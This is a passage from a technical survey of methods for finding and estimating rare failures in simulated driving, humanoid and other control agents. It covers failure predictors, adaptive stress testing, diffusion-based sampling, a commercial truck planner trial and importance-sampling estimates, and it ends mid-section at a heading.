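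The results also show that an agent's chance of crashing isn't simply difficulty times weakness. The typical finished driving agent crashed on one in five of the tracks that the search chose. Under that formula, a weaker agent could be at most five times as likely to crash on any track, since no agent can crash more than 100% of the time. If a weaker agent were 1,000 times as likely to crash, the finished one could crash on no track more than once in 1,000 attempts. The finished agents' failures must have been concentrated in a small number of starting conditions that remained very dangerous. Uesato and colleagues accept that the formula doesn't hold exactly, and gave the predictor θ as an input partly so that it could learn such differences between agents.

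### Replaying past failures

A tester can use the training log without a predictor by running the finished agent on every starting condition that caused a failure in training. Uesato and colleagues replayed failures of the least noisy agents first, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, finding a fall this way took a median of 10,000 episodes, 11 times fewer than with random testing but 300 times more than with the predictor. One of the five humanoids had learned to handle all its past failures, so replaying them found nothing and the tester had to go back to random testing.

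In driving, replaying the logged failures produced no crashes for any agent. The agents had trained on sharper turns than the test allowed, so fewer than 20 of those failures were on tracks that could be replayed. The predictor was trained on the same log but found a crash in five runs, so it must have learned something general about dangerous tracks.

Biagiola and Tonella's results for replay were more mixed. They compared it with random testing, the 2018 method of drawing many candidates and running the most dangerous, and Indago's search. Indago starts from a logged failure and repeatedly alters it to raise the predicted risk, focusing on the features that most affect the prediction. The table shows the average number of failures found in 100 tests.

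| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replay of past failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| 2018 method | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, best version for number of failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Replay was the best method in parking but no better than random testing for the humanoid. Replay finds fewer failures when the finished agent has learned to avoid more of its old ones. When Biagiola and Tonella trained agents in simpler surroundings to make them more robust to their logged failures, replay found only one or two failures per 100 tests in all three tasks.

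Biagiola and Tonella tested a reduced version of the 2018 method, so its much weaker results here than in its original experiment may not reflect the full method. Their predictor learned from only 194 to 270 logged failures per task and did not receive the training stage as an input. They also counted a humanoid or driving test as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten repeats, which excludes starting conditions that are only occasionally dangerous.

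They then trained the agents further on these failures, and in every task the agents learned to handle them. The failures therefore came from gaps in the agents' skill rather than from impossible tracks or poses.

### Later failure predictors

A search that keeps altering old failures can find the same failure many times. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended Indago with a second goal that rewards tests that differ from those already chosen. They grouped the failures by how the car or body moved and counted the groups. In parking, the new search found fewer failures than Indago (10 versus 14.5) but more kinds (7 versus 5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds versus Indago's 3, and for the humanoid both searches found one kind.

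Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, also excluded exact repeats of logged failures. In driving, one of their own searches produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were repeats. Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, so some of the 42 driving failures in Indago's best result may be repeats too.

DreamTest also changes what the predictor learns. Earlier predictors estimate the risk of failure directly from the starting condition. Xu and colleagues instead train a model on every step of the logged episodes to predict what the agent will do next and what it will then observe. From a new starting condition, the model generates several complete episodes and estimates how likely each is to end in failure, without running the simulator or the agent.

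With the 2018 search, 3,000 candidates per batch and 50 tests per task, an ensemble of ten such models found 6.6 new failures in parking, 21.5 in humanoid control and 12.2 in driving. Ensembles of yes-or-no predictors that use only the starting condition found 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4, respectively.

To test how much the generated episodes contributed, Xu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the same model's summary of the starting condition. They scored each version on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets a score equal to the failure rate. In driving, generating the episodes raised the score from 0.18 to 0.39. For the humanoid it made almost no difference (0.205 and 0.210), probably because the first pose and joint speeds largely determine whether the body will fall. This makes the humanoid a favourable case for the 2018 method, which uses only the starting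 condition.

### Do strong agents fail where weak ones did?

All these methods assume that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the two sets of failures look nothing alike. *CoachNet* (2021), which also trains a failure predictor on earlier versions of an agent, warns that the approach could become ineffective if the versions' failures are uncorrelated.

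Xu and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they reran the finished agents on thousands of logged starting conditions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failed in training, passed now | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passed in training, failed now | 20 | 406 | 291 |
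| Chance of failing now after a logged failure | about 40% | about 40% | about 60% |
| Chance of failing now after a logged pass | about 0.5% | about 4% | about 6% |

Given a logged failure, a new failure was about ten times as likely for the humanoid and the car, and about 90 times as likely for the parking agent. This strongly supports the assumption. But more than half of the finished humanoid's failures, and over 40 per cent of the car's, occurred at starting conditions that an earlier version had handled.

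Some of those changes are noise, because Xu and colleagues ran each case only once. From a pose that leads to a fall half the time, the same agent will often stand in one run and fall in the next. These agents also failed in 1 to 13 per cent of cases, so the figures may not apply to an agent that fails once in 110,000 cases.

Updates to driving software can also bring new failures. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested two learned driving planners before and after a series of updates, on 56 scenarios in each of 12 trials per planner. Across the trials, one planner went from pass to failure 146 times and from failure to pass 56 times. For the other, the counts were 107 and 23. Both planners got worse overall, so this is more an example of agents losing older skills than of a strong agent developing new weaknesses. Even so, a failure predictor trained only on the original planners would have had no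 failures to learn from in the scenarios that went from pass to failure.

Researchers also disagree about how much the danger of a situation depends on the agent. Bronstein and colleagues trained a model on the failures of several Waymo planners to score how difficult situations are for planners in general. Without retraining the model, they used its scores to choose training data for a substantially different planner. That planner had 15 per cent fewer collisions when its training emphasised difficult situations than when it trained on all the data, even though it used only a tenth as much. This suggests that many of the same situations are difficult for different planners, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured improvement from training, not the detection of rare failures.

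*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) takes the opposite view, that difficulty depends on the individual vehicle, and trains its predictor on the current driving model's own collisions. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) gives this view some support, because its predictor became less precise without information about the actions taken and the agent's estimates of future reward.

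A new skill could make the 2018 method fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one track in 100 has a hairpin bend and one in 2,000 has a very long straight. For most of training, the agent drives at moderate speed, crashing on a fifth of the hairpin tracks and never on the long straights. In the last 2,000 of the 150,000 logged episodes, it learns to take long straights at full speed, and from then on it always hits the wall at the next bend. By then it crashes on only one in 1,000 hairpin tracks.

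The log contains about 75 tracks with a long straight, and only about one of them ended in a crash. The predictor therefore estimates their risk at about 1 per cent, compared with up to 20 per cent for hairpins. Almost every batch of 1,000 tracks includes a hairpin, so the search tests hairpins every time and finds a crash after about 1,000 runs. But hairpins now cause one crash in 100,000 tracks, while long straights cause one in 2,000. The search has missed long straights, which cause 98 per cent of the crashes. Plain random testing would have found this cause in about 2,000 runs.

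The predictor takes the training stage as an input, so it could in principle learn that long straights become dangerous late in training, but it has only one crash to learn this from. Treating unfamiliar cases as risky wouldn't help either, because long straights are common in the log.

Testers can limit the damage by alternating guided runs with random ones. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods side by side when estimating failure rates, which at worst takes twice as many runs as random testing alone. The same precaution works when searching for failures. In the example, alternating would find the crash that follows a long straight in about 4,000 runs in total. But for an agent as reliable as the 2018 humanoid, a new failure of this kind could take more than 200,000 runs to find.

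## How can a search find the disturbances that make an agent fail?

A tester can use a failure predictor to choose how an episode begins, but not what happens later, such as a lorry pulling out. A tester who controls the simulator can choose those later events too. At every time step, the simulator needs a value for each thing the agent doesn't control, such as the error in a distance reading, a pedestrian's change of pace or a push against a robot's body. These values are the disturbances, and a random number generator normally supplies them. In a disturbance search, an algorithm picks them instead, looking for a sequence that ends in a crash or a fall. This gives the tester control over part of Z, the randomness in the formula for the failure rate.

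The disturbances in an episode with T steps form a sequence d = (d₁, …, d_T). If they account for everything random in the simulation, the same sequence always produces the same episode, so the tester can replay any failure exactly. But there are far more numbers to search than in the 2018 driving test, where 12 numbers describe a whole track. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) set six numbers per pedestrian at each step: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A 100-step episode with one pedestrian therefore has 600 numbers to choose.

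### Possible failures and likely ones

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish the tasks that such a search can have. The simplest, falsification, is to find any sequence that makes the agent fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability P(d), where P is a model of how often disturbances occur, built from data or expert judgement. The remaining task is to estimate the failure rate p, and a single failure is of little use for that, however likely it is. The tester needs the whole range of failures, each appearing as often as its probability warrants:

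P(d | failure) = P(d) / p if d makes the agent fail, and 0 otherwise.

Falsification on its own is often too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a tester can almost always find a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The tester learns nothing about this particular agent from such a crash. A probability model lets the search skip such cases and look for failures that might realistically happen.

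Suppose a sensor's position error at each step follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, independently of the other steps. Each error lowers the logarithm of the sequence's probability by half its square. One error of 4 metres lowers it by 8, and ten errors of 1.5 metres lower it by 11.25. The single large error is therefore about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the ten smaller ones. If both sequences cause a crash, a search for the most likely failure should return the one with the large error.

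The most likely single failure can account for only a small share of all failures. Suppose one failing sequence has a probability of 1 in a million, and 5,000 others, all variations on a different mistake, each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. Together, the others occur once in 2,000 episodes, so repairing only the first would remove 0.2 per cent of the failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

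Adaptive stress testing treats the search for the most likely failure as a decision problem, which a second agent, the adversary, learns to solve. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes this process as a loop. The adversary chooses the disturbances for the next time step, the simulator applies them, and the agent under test observes the result and acts. The simulator then returns the probability of those disturbances and whether the agent has failed, and the adversary's reward is calculated from both. The loop repeats until the agent fails or the time limit is reached.

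In the basic version, the reward at each ordinary step is log P(d_t), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A failure ends the episode with no further penalty, while an episode that ends without one receives a penalty large enough that any failure scores higher. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The failure sequence with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely one.

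In their pedestrian tests, Koren and colleagues penalised the adversary for every episode that ended without a collision. The penalty was 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end, so it was 12,000 points at 2 metres and 15,000 at 5 metres. They included the distance because a fixed penalty would be the same for every safe episode. With it, the adversary could learn to bring the car and pedestrian closer together before it had caused a single collision.

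Lee and colleagues developed the method for aircraft. They searched for near mid-air collisions in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, and reported those they found to its developers. Their adversary chose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it needed no access to the system's internal workings. They also built a version that runs an old and a new system side by side and searches for disturbances that make only the new one fail. This is useful for testing software updates, and it should filter out most unavoidable collisions, since the old system would have them too.

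Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a simple hand-written rule and ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. A neural-network adversary found a collision in each of three scenarios, using between 800,000 and a million simulator steps. In one, the pedestrian walked almost straight across and the car reacted too late, which showed that the car should watch for pedestrians before they step into the road. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the collision did not suggest any improvement to the car.

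Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method also returned the same type of failure repeatedly. In all 25 failures it returned for a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, a pedestrian approached a car that had already stopped. They then added a bonus for failures in which the road users' paths differed from those in the failures already found. Of the next 25 failures, pedestrians caused 15, the leading car braked too little in 4, and the second car came too close to the first in 6.

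In a separate experiment, they counted a collision only if the car had broken the formal driving rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In most of the collisions this search found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor error led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A bonus for variety brings out different failures, but not in the proportions in which they would occur. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, aim for those proportions with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to examples bit by bit, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into new examples that resemble the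 originals. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the method makes them steadily more dangerous:

1. Draw sequences at random from P, run the agent on each, and record how close it came to failing. Set a threshold that separates off the most dangerous 30 per cent, and train the model on the sequences and their scores.
2. Have the model generate new sequences with target scores between the threshold and outright failure, and run the agent on them.
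3. Move the threshold so that it separates off the most dangerous 30 per cent of the new runs.
4. Retrain the model on the dangerous sequences collected so far, and return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The share is adjustable, and Delecki and colleagues set it to 50 per cent in four of their five test problems and 30 per cent in the fifth.

The cross-entropy method follows the same scheme, but it usually describes the dangerous cases with one or two bell curves, which may not fit them. For example, an inverted pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and too simple a model may learn only one of these. An adversary in adaptive stress testing also often settles on a single failure, because it is rewarded for finding the best one.

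In one problem, Delecki and colleagues simulated a moon lander that missed its landing pad because of sensor errors about once in 1.8 million attempts. To learn what these failures looked like, they collected 1,000 of them by random testing, which took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then gave each search method 100,000 runs, in which random testing would probably have found no failures.

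| Moon lander | Generated sequences that failed | Real failures with a close match among the generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most reliably, but it reproduced almost none of the ways the lander fails by itself. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) made a similar comparison for driving. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method generated too few failures of two kinds and far too many of a rare kind, while the diffusion model matched the distribution of failures better.

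### A trial on commercial truck software

Until 2026, researchers had tried these methods almost entirely on simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied both methods to the planning software of Torc Robotics, an American self-driving truck company. Torc supported the work and employs three of the authors. In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and at each step the search adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

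Warner and colleagues took the size of the errors from a specification. The standard deviation was 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance along the road, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and a little over 20 centimetres sideways. They treat these values as the largest errors a sensor may make and still meet its requirements, so they did not need to measure a real sensor.

The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following traffic and a common target in earlier studies, crashed in 40 per cent of random runs, while Torc's planner crashed in none of 2,000. By the rule of three, the planner's failure rate in this scenario is below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

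| | Plain random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions during training | – | 877 | 24 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Test runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 9 runs (3%) |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision in the test | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

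Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, but diffusion-based sampling found far likelier collisions. The average log-probabilities of the two sets of collisions differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10^600. The errors in the nine diffusion collisions were about as likely as those in an ordinary random run. This is compatible with 2,000 random runs without a collision, because few error sequences of that likelihood cause one.

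The adversary's reward helps to explain the improbable errors. In theory, the penalty for a safe episode only has to be large. In practice, with a penalty of 10,000, the adversary scores better by crashing the truck even if its errors lower the log-probability by thousands, and once it crashes the truck reliably it may never find more probable errors that also cause a crash. When Warner and colleagues trained adversaries for 300 episodes with different settings, a penalty of 10,000 led to collisions in 96 per cent of episodes, with an average log-probability of −5,360. A penalty of 500 led to collisions in 45 per cent, with an average of −2,465.

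With other settings, the search could make the truck look safe. When the learning rate, which controls how much the adversary changes after each batch of experience, was 0.0003, 96 per cent of the episodes ended in a collision. With a rate about three times as high or a sixth as high, only 3 per cent did. A search that finds no failures may therefore have had the wrong settings. It also can't support an upper limit on the failure rate like the one given by the rule of three, which requires runs drawn from the test distribution. In an overview of these methods, the Stanford AI Lab says it is an open question how sure a tester can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

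Warner and colleagues attributed five of the nine diffusion collisions to the planner and classed the other four as physically unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have needed to brake harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. That label is debatable because the required braking passed the limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact, when a truck that had simply reacted too late could not have avoided the collision either. Deciding whether the planner could have prevented those four collisions would require examining its earlier actions. In ten more runs, the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but avoided it.

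### Summarising hundreds of failures

A list of several hundred error sequences is hard for an engineer to use, so Warner and colleagues looked for patterns in 300 failures that adaptive stress testing had caused. They used principal component analysis, which approximates every sequence as a weighted sum of a few basic patterns. They then sorted the results into three groups with K-means, a standard clustering method, and converted each group back into one typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure".

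The sideways errors followed much the same pattern in all the failures, while the errors along the road varied more. The errors just before impact mattered most. When Warner and colleagues replayed the three eigenfailures, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried, so these three captured enough of the 300 failures to reproduce them. An engineer can test a repaired planner on those three first.

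The summary is incomplete, since the first three basic patterns accounted for only 40 per cent of the variation. It also describes the adversary's behaviour as much as the truck's. To cause a collision, the errors had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but the typical sequences first shifted it to the right, which Warner and colleagues consider unnecessary. Grouping the diffusion failures would reveal more about the planner's likely weaknesses, but nine collisions are too few to group.

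In the trial, both searches found collisions that plain random testing missed in a mature commercial planner. The trial covered only one cut-in scenario and versions of it with the cut-in distance changed by 5 metres, and nobody has checked the collisions against a real truck. The planner also isn't a learned agent in the sense that the 2018 car and humanoid are. It generates possible paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules and refines the choice by mathematical optimisation. The results therefore provide little evidence about end-to-end drivers, in which a neural network turns camera images directly into a driving plan.

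### Other drivers as the disturbance

Researchers had already used learned adversaries against neural networks. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained an adversary to drive the car in front of the agent under test, without altering the agent's sensors. The agent had to follow this car at a gap of two seconds. The adversary could only accelerate and brake, within limits typical of highway driving, and its reward rose as the gap shrank. In every collision, the agent ran into the car ahead, so it would normally be at fault.

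They tested two followers, one trained to imitate a driver and one trained by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated tests, and the imitation learner looked safer because it never came closer than 24 metres to the car in front, compared with 8 metres for the other. But in the adversarial tests, the imitation learner crashed 11,227 times over 50,000 five-minute episodes, while the reinforcement learner crashed 16 times over the same number. All 16 crashes happened when the lead car could drive faster than any car the follower had met in training.

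The collisions showed that when the gap was longer than two seconds, the imitation learner kept accelerating to close it, even if the car ahead was already braking hard. Each adversary tended to exploit this flaw in only one way. One alternated between speeding up and slowing down, while another slowed sharply, pulled away and then braked as the follower caught up. Kuutti and colleagues therefore recommend combining several training runs. They had no model of how often real drivers behave like this, so the 11,227 collisions reveal a weakness but can't be used to estimate how often it would appear on the road.

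### Starting from near misses

A tester can also save effort by starting with episodes that almost went wrong. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that searches recordings of collision-free drives in the CARLA simulator. It looks for moments when another road user crossed the agent's path or would have come close after a slight change in speed or direction. It then takes a 6- or 10-second clip around each of the riskiest moments and reruns it with small changes, such as replacing a car with a faster model or altering the nearest vehicle's steering.

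Naziri and colleagues tested InterFuser and Transfuser, two learned drivers that use cameras and a laser scanner. With 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per route, Foresee found 122 collisions. Choosing the moments at random found 53, and SelfOracle, a tool that flags unfamiliar camera images, found 88. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. For Transfuser, Foresee found 28 collisions and random choice found 21. The researchers also tried every second of every InterFuser drive, which took about 43 days of computing. With 10-second clips, Foresee found about 40 per cent as many collisions as this exhaustive search.

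Foresee makes few changes, but they can be large, because it can set the nearest vehicle's steering to any value that CARLA accepts. A simulator also accepts manoeuvres that hardly any driver would make, so staying within its limits does not guarantee realism, although Naziri and colleagues treat it as if it does. The collisions are possible, but their probability is unknown, as with those caused by Kuutti and colleagues' adversary.

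### When is a found failure too improbable or too unfair to count?

Whether a failure is too improbable depends on the model P, and a convenient model can be badly wrong. Both the aircraft studies and the truck trial treat the disturbances at each step as independent of earlier ones. Suppose again that errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Under independence, an error of 1.5 metres that lasts for 20 steps is about 6 billion times less likely than no error. But if a reflection or a hidden wheel causes an error in a real sensor, the error will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, so a lasting error may be almost as likely as a brief one. Some of the truck collisions that look impossibly unlikely under the model may therefore be more likely in reality, but only measurements of real sensor errors could show whether they are.

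Fairness needs a separate standard, because a likely collision can still be one that no driver could have prevented. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which describes how a careful and competent driver would react. They replay each collision with the other car's path unchanged and a model of this driver in place of the agent. If the model avoids the collision, they hold the agent responsible. By this rule, the agent was responsible for 7 per cent of the collisions from STRIVE and 45 per cent of those from SafeSim, both earlier generators, and for 89 per cent of those from their own generator, CARS.

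Whether a failure is attributed to the agent depends on the model driver. Under two alternative models, the share attributed to the agent for CARS was 80 and 97 per cent, and the agent was responsible under all three models in only 74 per cent of cases. The main model can brake but cannot steer away from the agent's original path, so a failure may not be attributed to the agent even when it should have swerved. At roundabouts, where braking alone often doesn't help, the share attributed to the agent fell to 58 per cent.

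Simpler rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at any moment before it, the agent had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop, which is about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. Almost any driver has that much room at some point, so crashes are readily classed as avoidable under this rule. Under the rule in the truck trial, a crash counts as unavoidable if the situation becomes hopeless, even at the last moment. *Teach-to-Crash* describes its measure as only "weak evidence" of a weakness that engineers could correct.

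A tester who ignores whether the agent could have avoided a collision may choose the wrong search method. When *SaFeR* (2026) compared several generators of dangerous traffic, the one that caused the most collisions produced mostly unavoidable ones. *SaFeR*'s own generator keeps the behaviour of other road users natural by limiting them to movements that are likely under a model of human driving. A separate feasibility constraint deals with unavoidable collisions.

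An engineer who wants to repair an agent can reasonably set unavoidable collisions aside, but they still count towards the failure rate p, which includes collisions regardless of blame. If an oncoming car swerves at the last moment and causes a collision, that collision belongs in p with its real probability, however small. The tester should exclude a collision altogether only if it depends on something impossible, such as a car accelerating faster than its tyres allow. In STRIVE's scenarios, the attacking car broke such physical limits in 36 per cent of time steps on average, compared with 0.04 per cent for CARS.

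## How is a failure rate estimated when the tests are not chosen at random?

Guided tests make failures more common, so the share of guided tests that end in failure overstates the failure rate. In the 2018 search experiment, the typical driving agent crashed in one in five guided tests but on only one in 1,000 random tracks. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report a failure rate without any statistical evidence that it reflects real outcomes. A tester can estimate the true rate from guided tests by weighting each failure to correct for how much the tester favoured cases of that kind, a method called importance sampling.

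Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in the test distribution and f*(x) the chance that the agent fails from it. The failure rate is then p = Σ P(x) f*(x), summed over all starting conditions. The tester draws cases with other probabilities, q(x), and counts each failure as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. After n runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. If the tester runs hairpin tracks ten times as often as they occur, each crash on a hairpin counts as a tenth of a crash.

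The average contribution of one run shows why this works:

Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f*(x) = Σ P(x) f*(x) = p.

Because q cancels, the estimate is right on average whichever cases the tester favours, as long as q gives some chance of being tested to every case from which the agent can fail.

### Which cases to favour

Although every permitted q gives the right answer on average, a bad one gives estimates that vary wildly from one test to the next. The variance, the average squared error of the estimate, is

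(1/n) [Σ P(x)² f*(x)/q(x) − p²].

Only the sum depends on q. Since the q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this sum can never be smaller than (Σ P(x)√f*(x))², and that it reaches this minimum when

q(x) is proportional to P(x) √f*(x).

Uesato and colleagues point out that the square root appears only because the outcome is partly random. If the starting condition fully determined the outcome, f*(x) would always be 0 or 1, so taking its square root would change nothing. The best plan would then be to test only failing cases, in their natural proportions. Every failure would have weight p, so a single run would give the exact failure rate, but the tester would already have to know p to calculate the weight.

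To see the effect of the square root, suppose that 99.9 per cent of cases are ordinary and fail with probability 1 in a million, while 0.1 per cent are hard and fail with probability 1 in 100. The true failure rate is about 11 per million, of which the hard cases contribute 10. The table compares three ways of allocating a million runs.

| Share of tests on hard cases | Weight of a hard failure | Weight of an ordinary failure | Typical error of the estimate |
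|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (plain random testing) | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 9% (the best q) | 0.011 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 91% (their share of all failures) | 0.0011 | 11 | 30% |

With the best q, the tester runs about 91,000 hard cases and sees about 910 failures, which add up to 10 after weighting. The other 909,000 runs produce about one failure, which counts as 1.1. The total is 11 per million, which matches the true rate, and the variance is one ninth of what plain random testing gives.

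The last row gives too many of the tests to hard cases, even though they cause 91 per cent of the failures. The tester would run only 91,000 ordinary cases and would usually see none of them fail, which gives an estimate of 10 per million. About one time in eleven, an ordinary case would fail, count as 11 failures, and raise the estimate to 21 per million. The variance is the same as if the tester had ignored the predictor. Hard cases fail so often that a modest number of tests measures their risk well, and the remaining runs are more useful on ordinary cases.

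The ordinary cases also limit how much the variance can be reduced. If the tester knew that they never failed, the tester could use every test on the hard cases, and the variance would fall about 1,000-fold.

### Rejection sampling and the tuning exponent

The tester doesn't know f*, so Uesato and colleagues substitute the failure predictor f, trained on the failures of weaker agents. They draw cases from q by rejection sampling:

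1. Draw a case from the test distribution.
2. Keep it with probability f(x)^α, where α is a number the tester chooses. Otherwise discard it, without running the agent, and draw again.
3. Run the agent on the case that was kept. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total.
4. After n runs, multiply the total by Z/n, where Z is the average of f(x)^α over a very large number of random cases.

The weight of a failure is therefore Z/f(x)^α. Because P(x) cancels, the tester must be able to draw cases but doesn't have to calculate their probabilities, which is convenient for the randomly generated racing tracks.

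In the example, a perfect predictor with α = 1/2 would keep one ordinary case in 1,000 and one hard case in 10. The tester would draw about 910 cases for each one the agent runs. This is practical because the predictor scores a case much faster than the simulator runs it.

An exponent α of 1/2 is best if the predictor is accurate, and an exponent of 0 gives plain random testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger exponent if the predictor overestimates the risk and a smaller one if it underestimates it. Suppose the predictor correctly puts the risk of hard cases at 1 in 100 but puts ordinary ones at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. Hard cases then look only 100 times as risky as ordinary ones, so an exponent of 1/2 gives them 10 times the weight when it should be 100 times. Setting α to 1 restores the factor of 100. If the predictor exaggerates every risk by the same factor, no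 adjustment is needed, because that factor appears in both Z and f(x)^α and cancels.

### When the predictor misses the danger

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose the predictor rates the hard cases as 10,000 times safer than the ordinary ones. With α = 1/2, the tester runs the hard cases a hundred times less often than they occur, or about ten times in a million runs. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of those ten fails. If none fails, the estimate depends only on the ordinary cases and usually comes out between 0 and 3 per million, although the true rate is 11 per million.

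In the remaining 10 per cent of attempts, a hard case fails, counts as 100, and makes the estimate about nine times too high. These large errors balance the low estimates, so the method is still right on average. But a tester normally makes only one estimate, and it will probably be too low. When it is, the tester cannot tell from the data, because every failure has a weight close to 1 and the calculated margin of error is small, just as in a sound test of a very safe agent. Plain random testing would have produced about 11 failures in the same number of runs, so the predictor made this test worse.

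Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates some cases and runs are limited. They expect this to be uncommon, since a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk. Their precaution of running plain random tests alongside guided ones also helps. If the random tests produce at least several failures, the tester uses the estimate from those tests, and otherwise uses the weighted one. This would avoid the error in the example above. But when an agent is so reliable that random tests produce no failures, the tester has to use the weighted estimate and has no way to check it.

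Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use an older precaution called defensive importance sampling. They draw a fixed share of the cases from the true distribution and the rest from the region that looks dangerous, and treat the whole mixture as q. If half the cases come from the true distribution, q(x) is always at least half of P(x), so no weight can exceed 2. In the example, the tester would run about 500 hard cases and see about five failures, each with a weight of nearly 2. The chance of missing the hard cases altogether falls from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Even with a useless predictor, the variance is at most about twice that of plain random testing.

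Because the weights have a maximum, Dietrich and colleagues can also calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the test and W is the largest possible weight. If the agent never fails, the first two terms are zero. At 95 per cent confidence with W = 2, the limit is then about 17/n, which is much weaker than the 3/n that the rule of three gives for plain random tests. The weighted limit is therefore useful only if the guided tests do find failures and those failures have small weights.

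Dietrich and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-rotor drone, which failed if it left a set range of heights. The true failure rate was about 0.0137. After a million runs, the weighted limit was 0.0138, and the limit from plain random testing was 0.0143. The improvement is small, and the drone failed more than once in 100 flights, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works when failures are rare.

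### The 2018 estimates

With this weighted method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three in 95 per cent of attempts. For the humanoid, that is about a twentieth of the number of episodes used in training, while plain random testing needed nearly twice the training number.

Estimating the failure rate this way reduces the number of tests needed, compared with plain random testing, by roughly 14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid. The reductions were far larger, 198-fold and 3,100-fold, when the same predictors only had to find a failure. An estimate has to account for every kind of failure, including those the predictor rates as unlikely, whereas a search can keep returning to the most obvious weakness.

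For the same reason, the results are good evidence that the predictors did not miss most of the failures. If they had, most estimates would have been less than a third of the true rate, and the method would have failed the test. But a predictor that missed half of the failures could still have passed, because half the true rate is within a factor of three. Uesato and colleagues also tried stricter and looser standards, and the weighted method needed far fewer runs under those too.

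### Choosing among 50 humanoids

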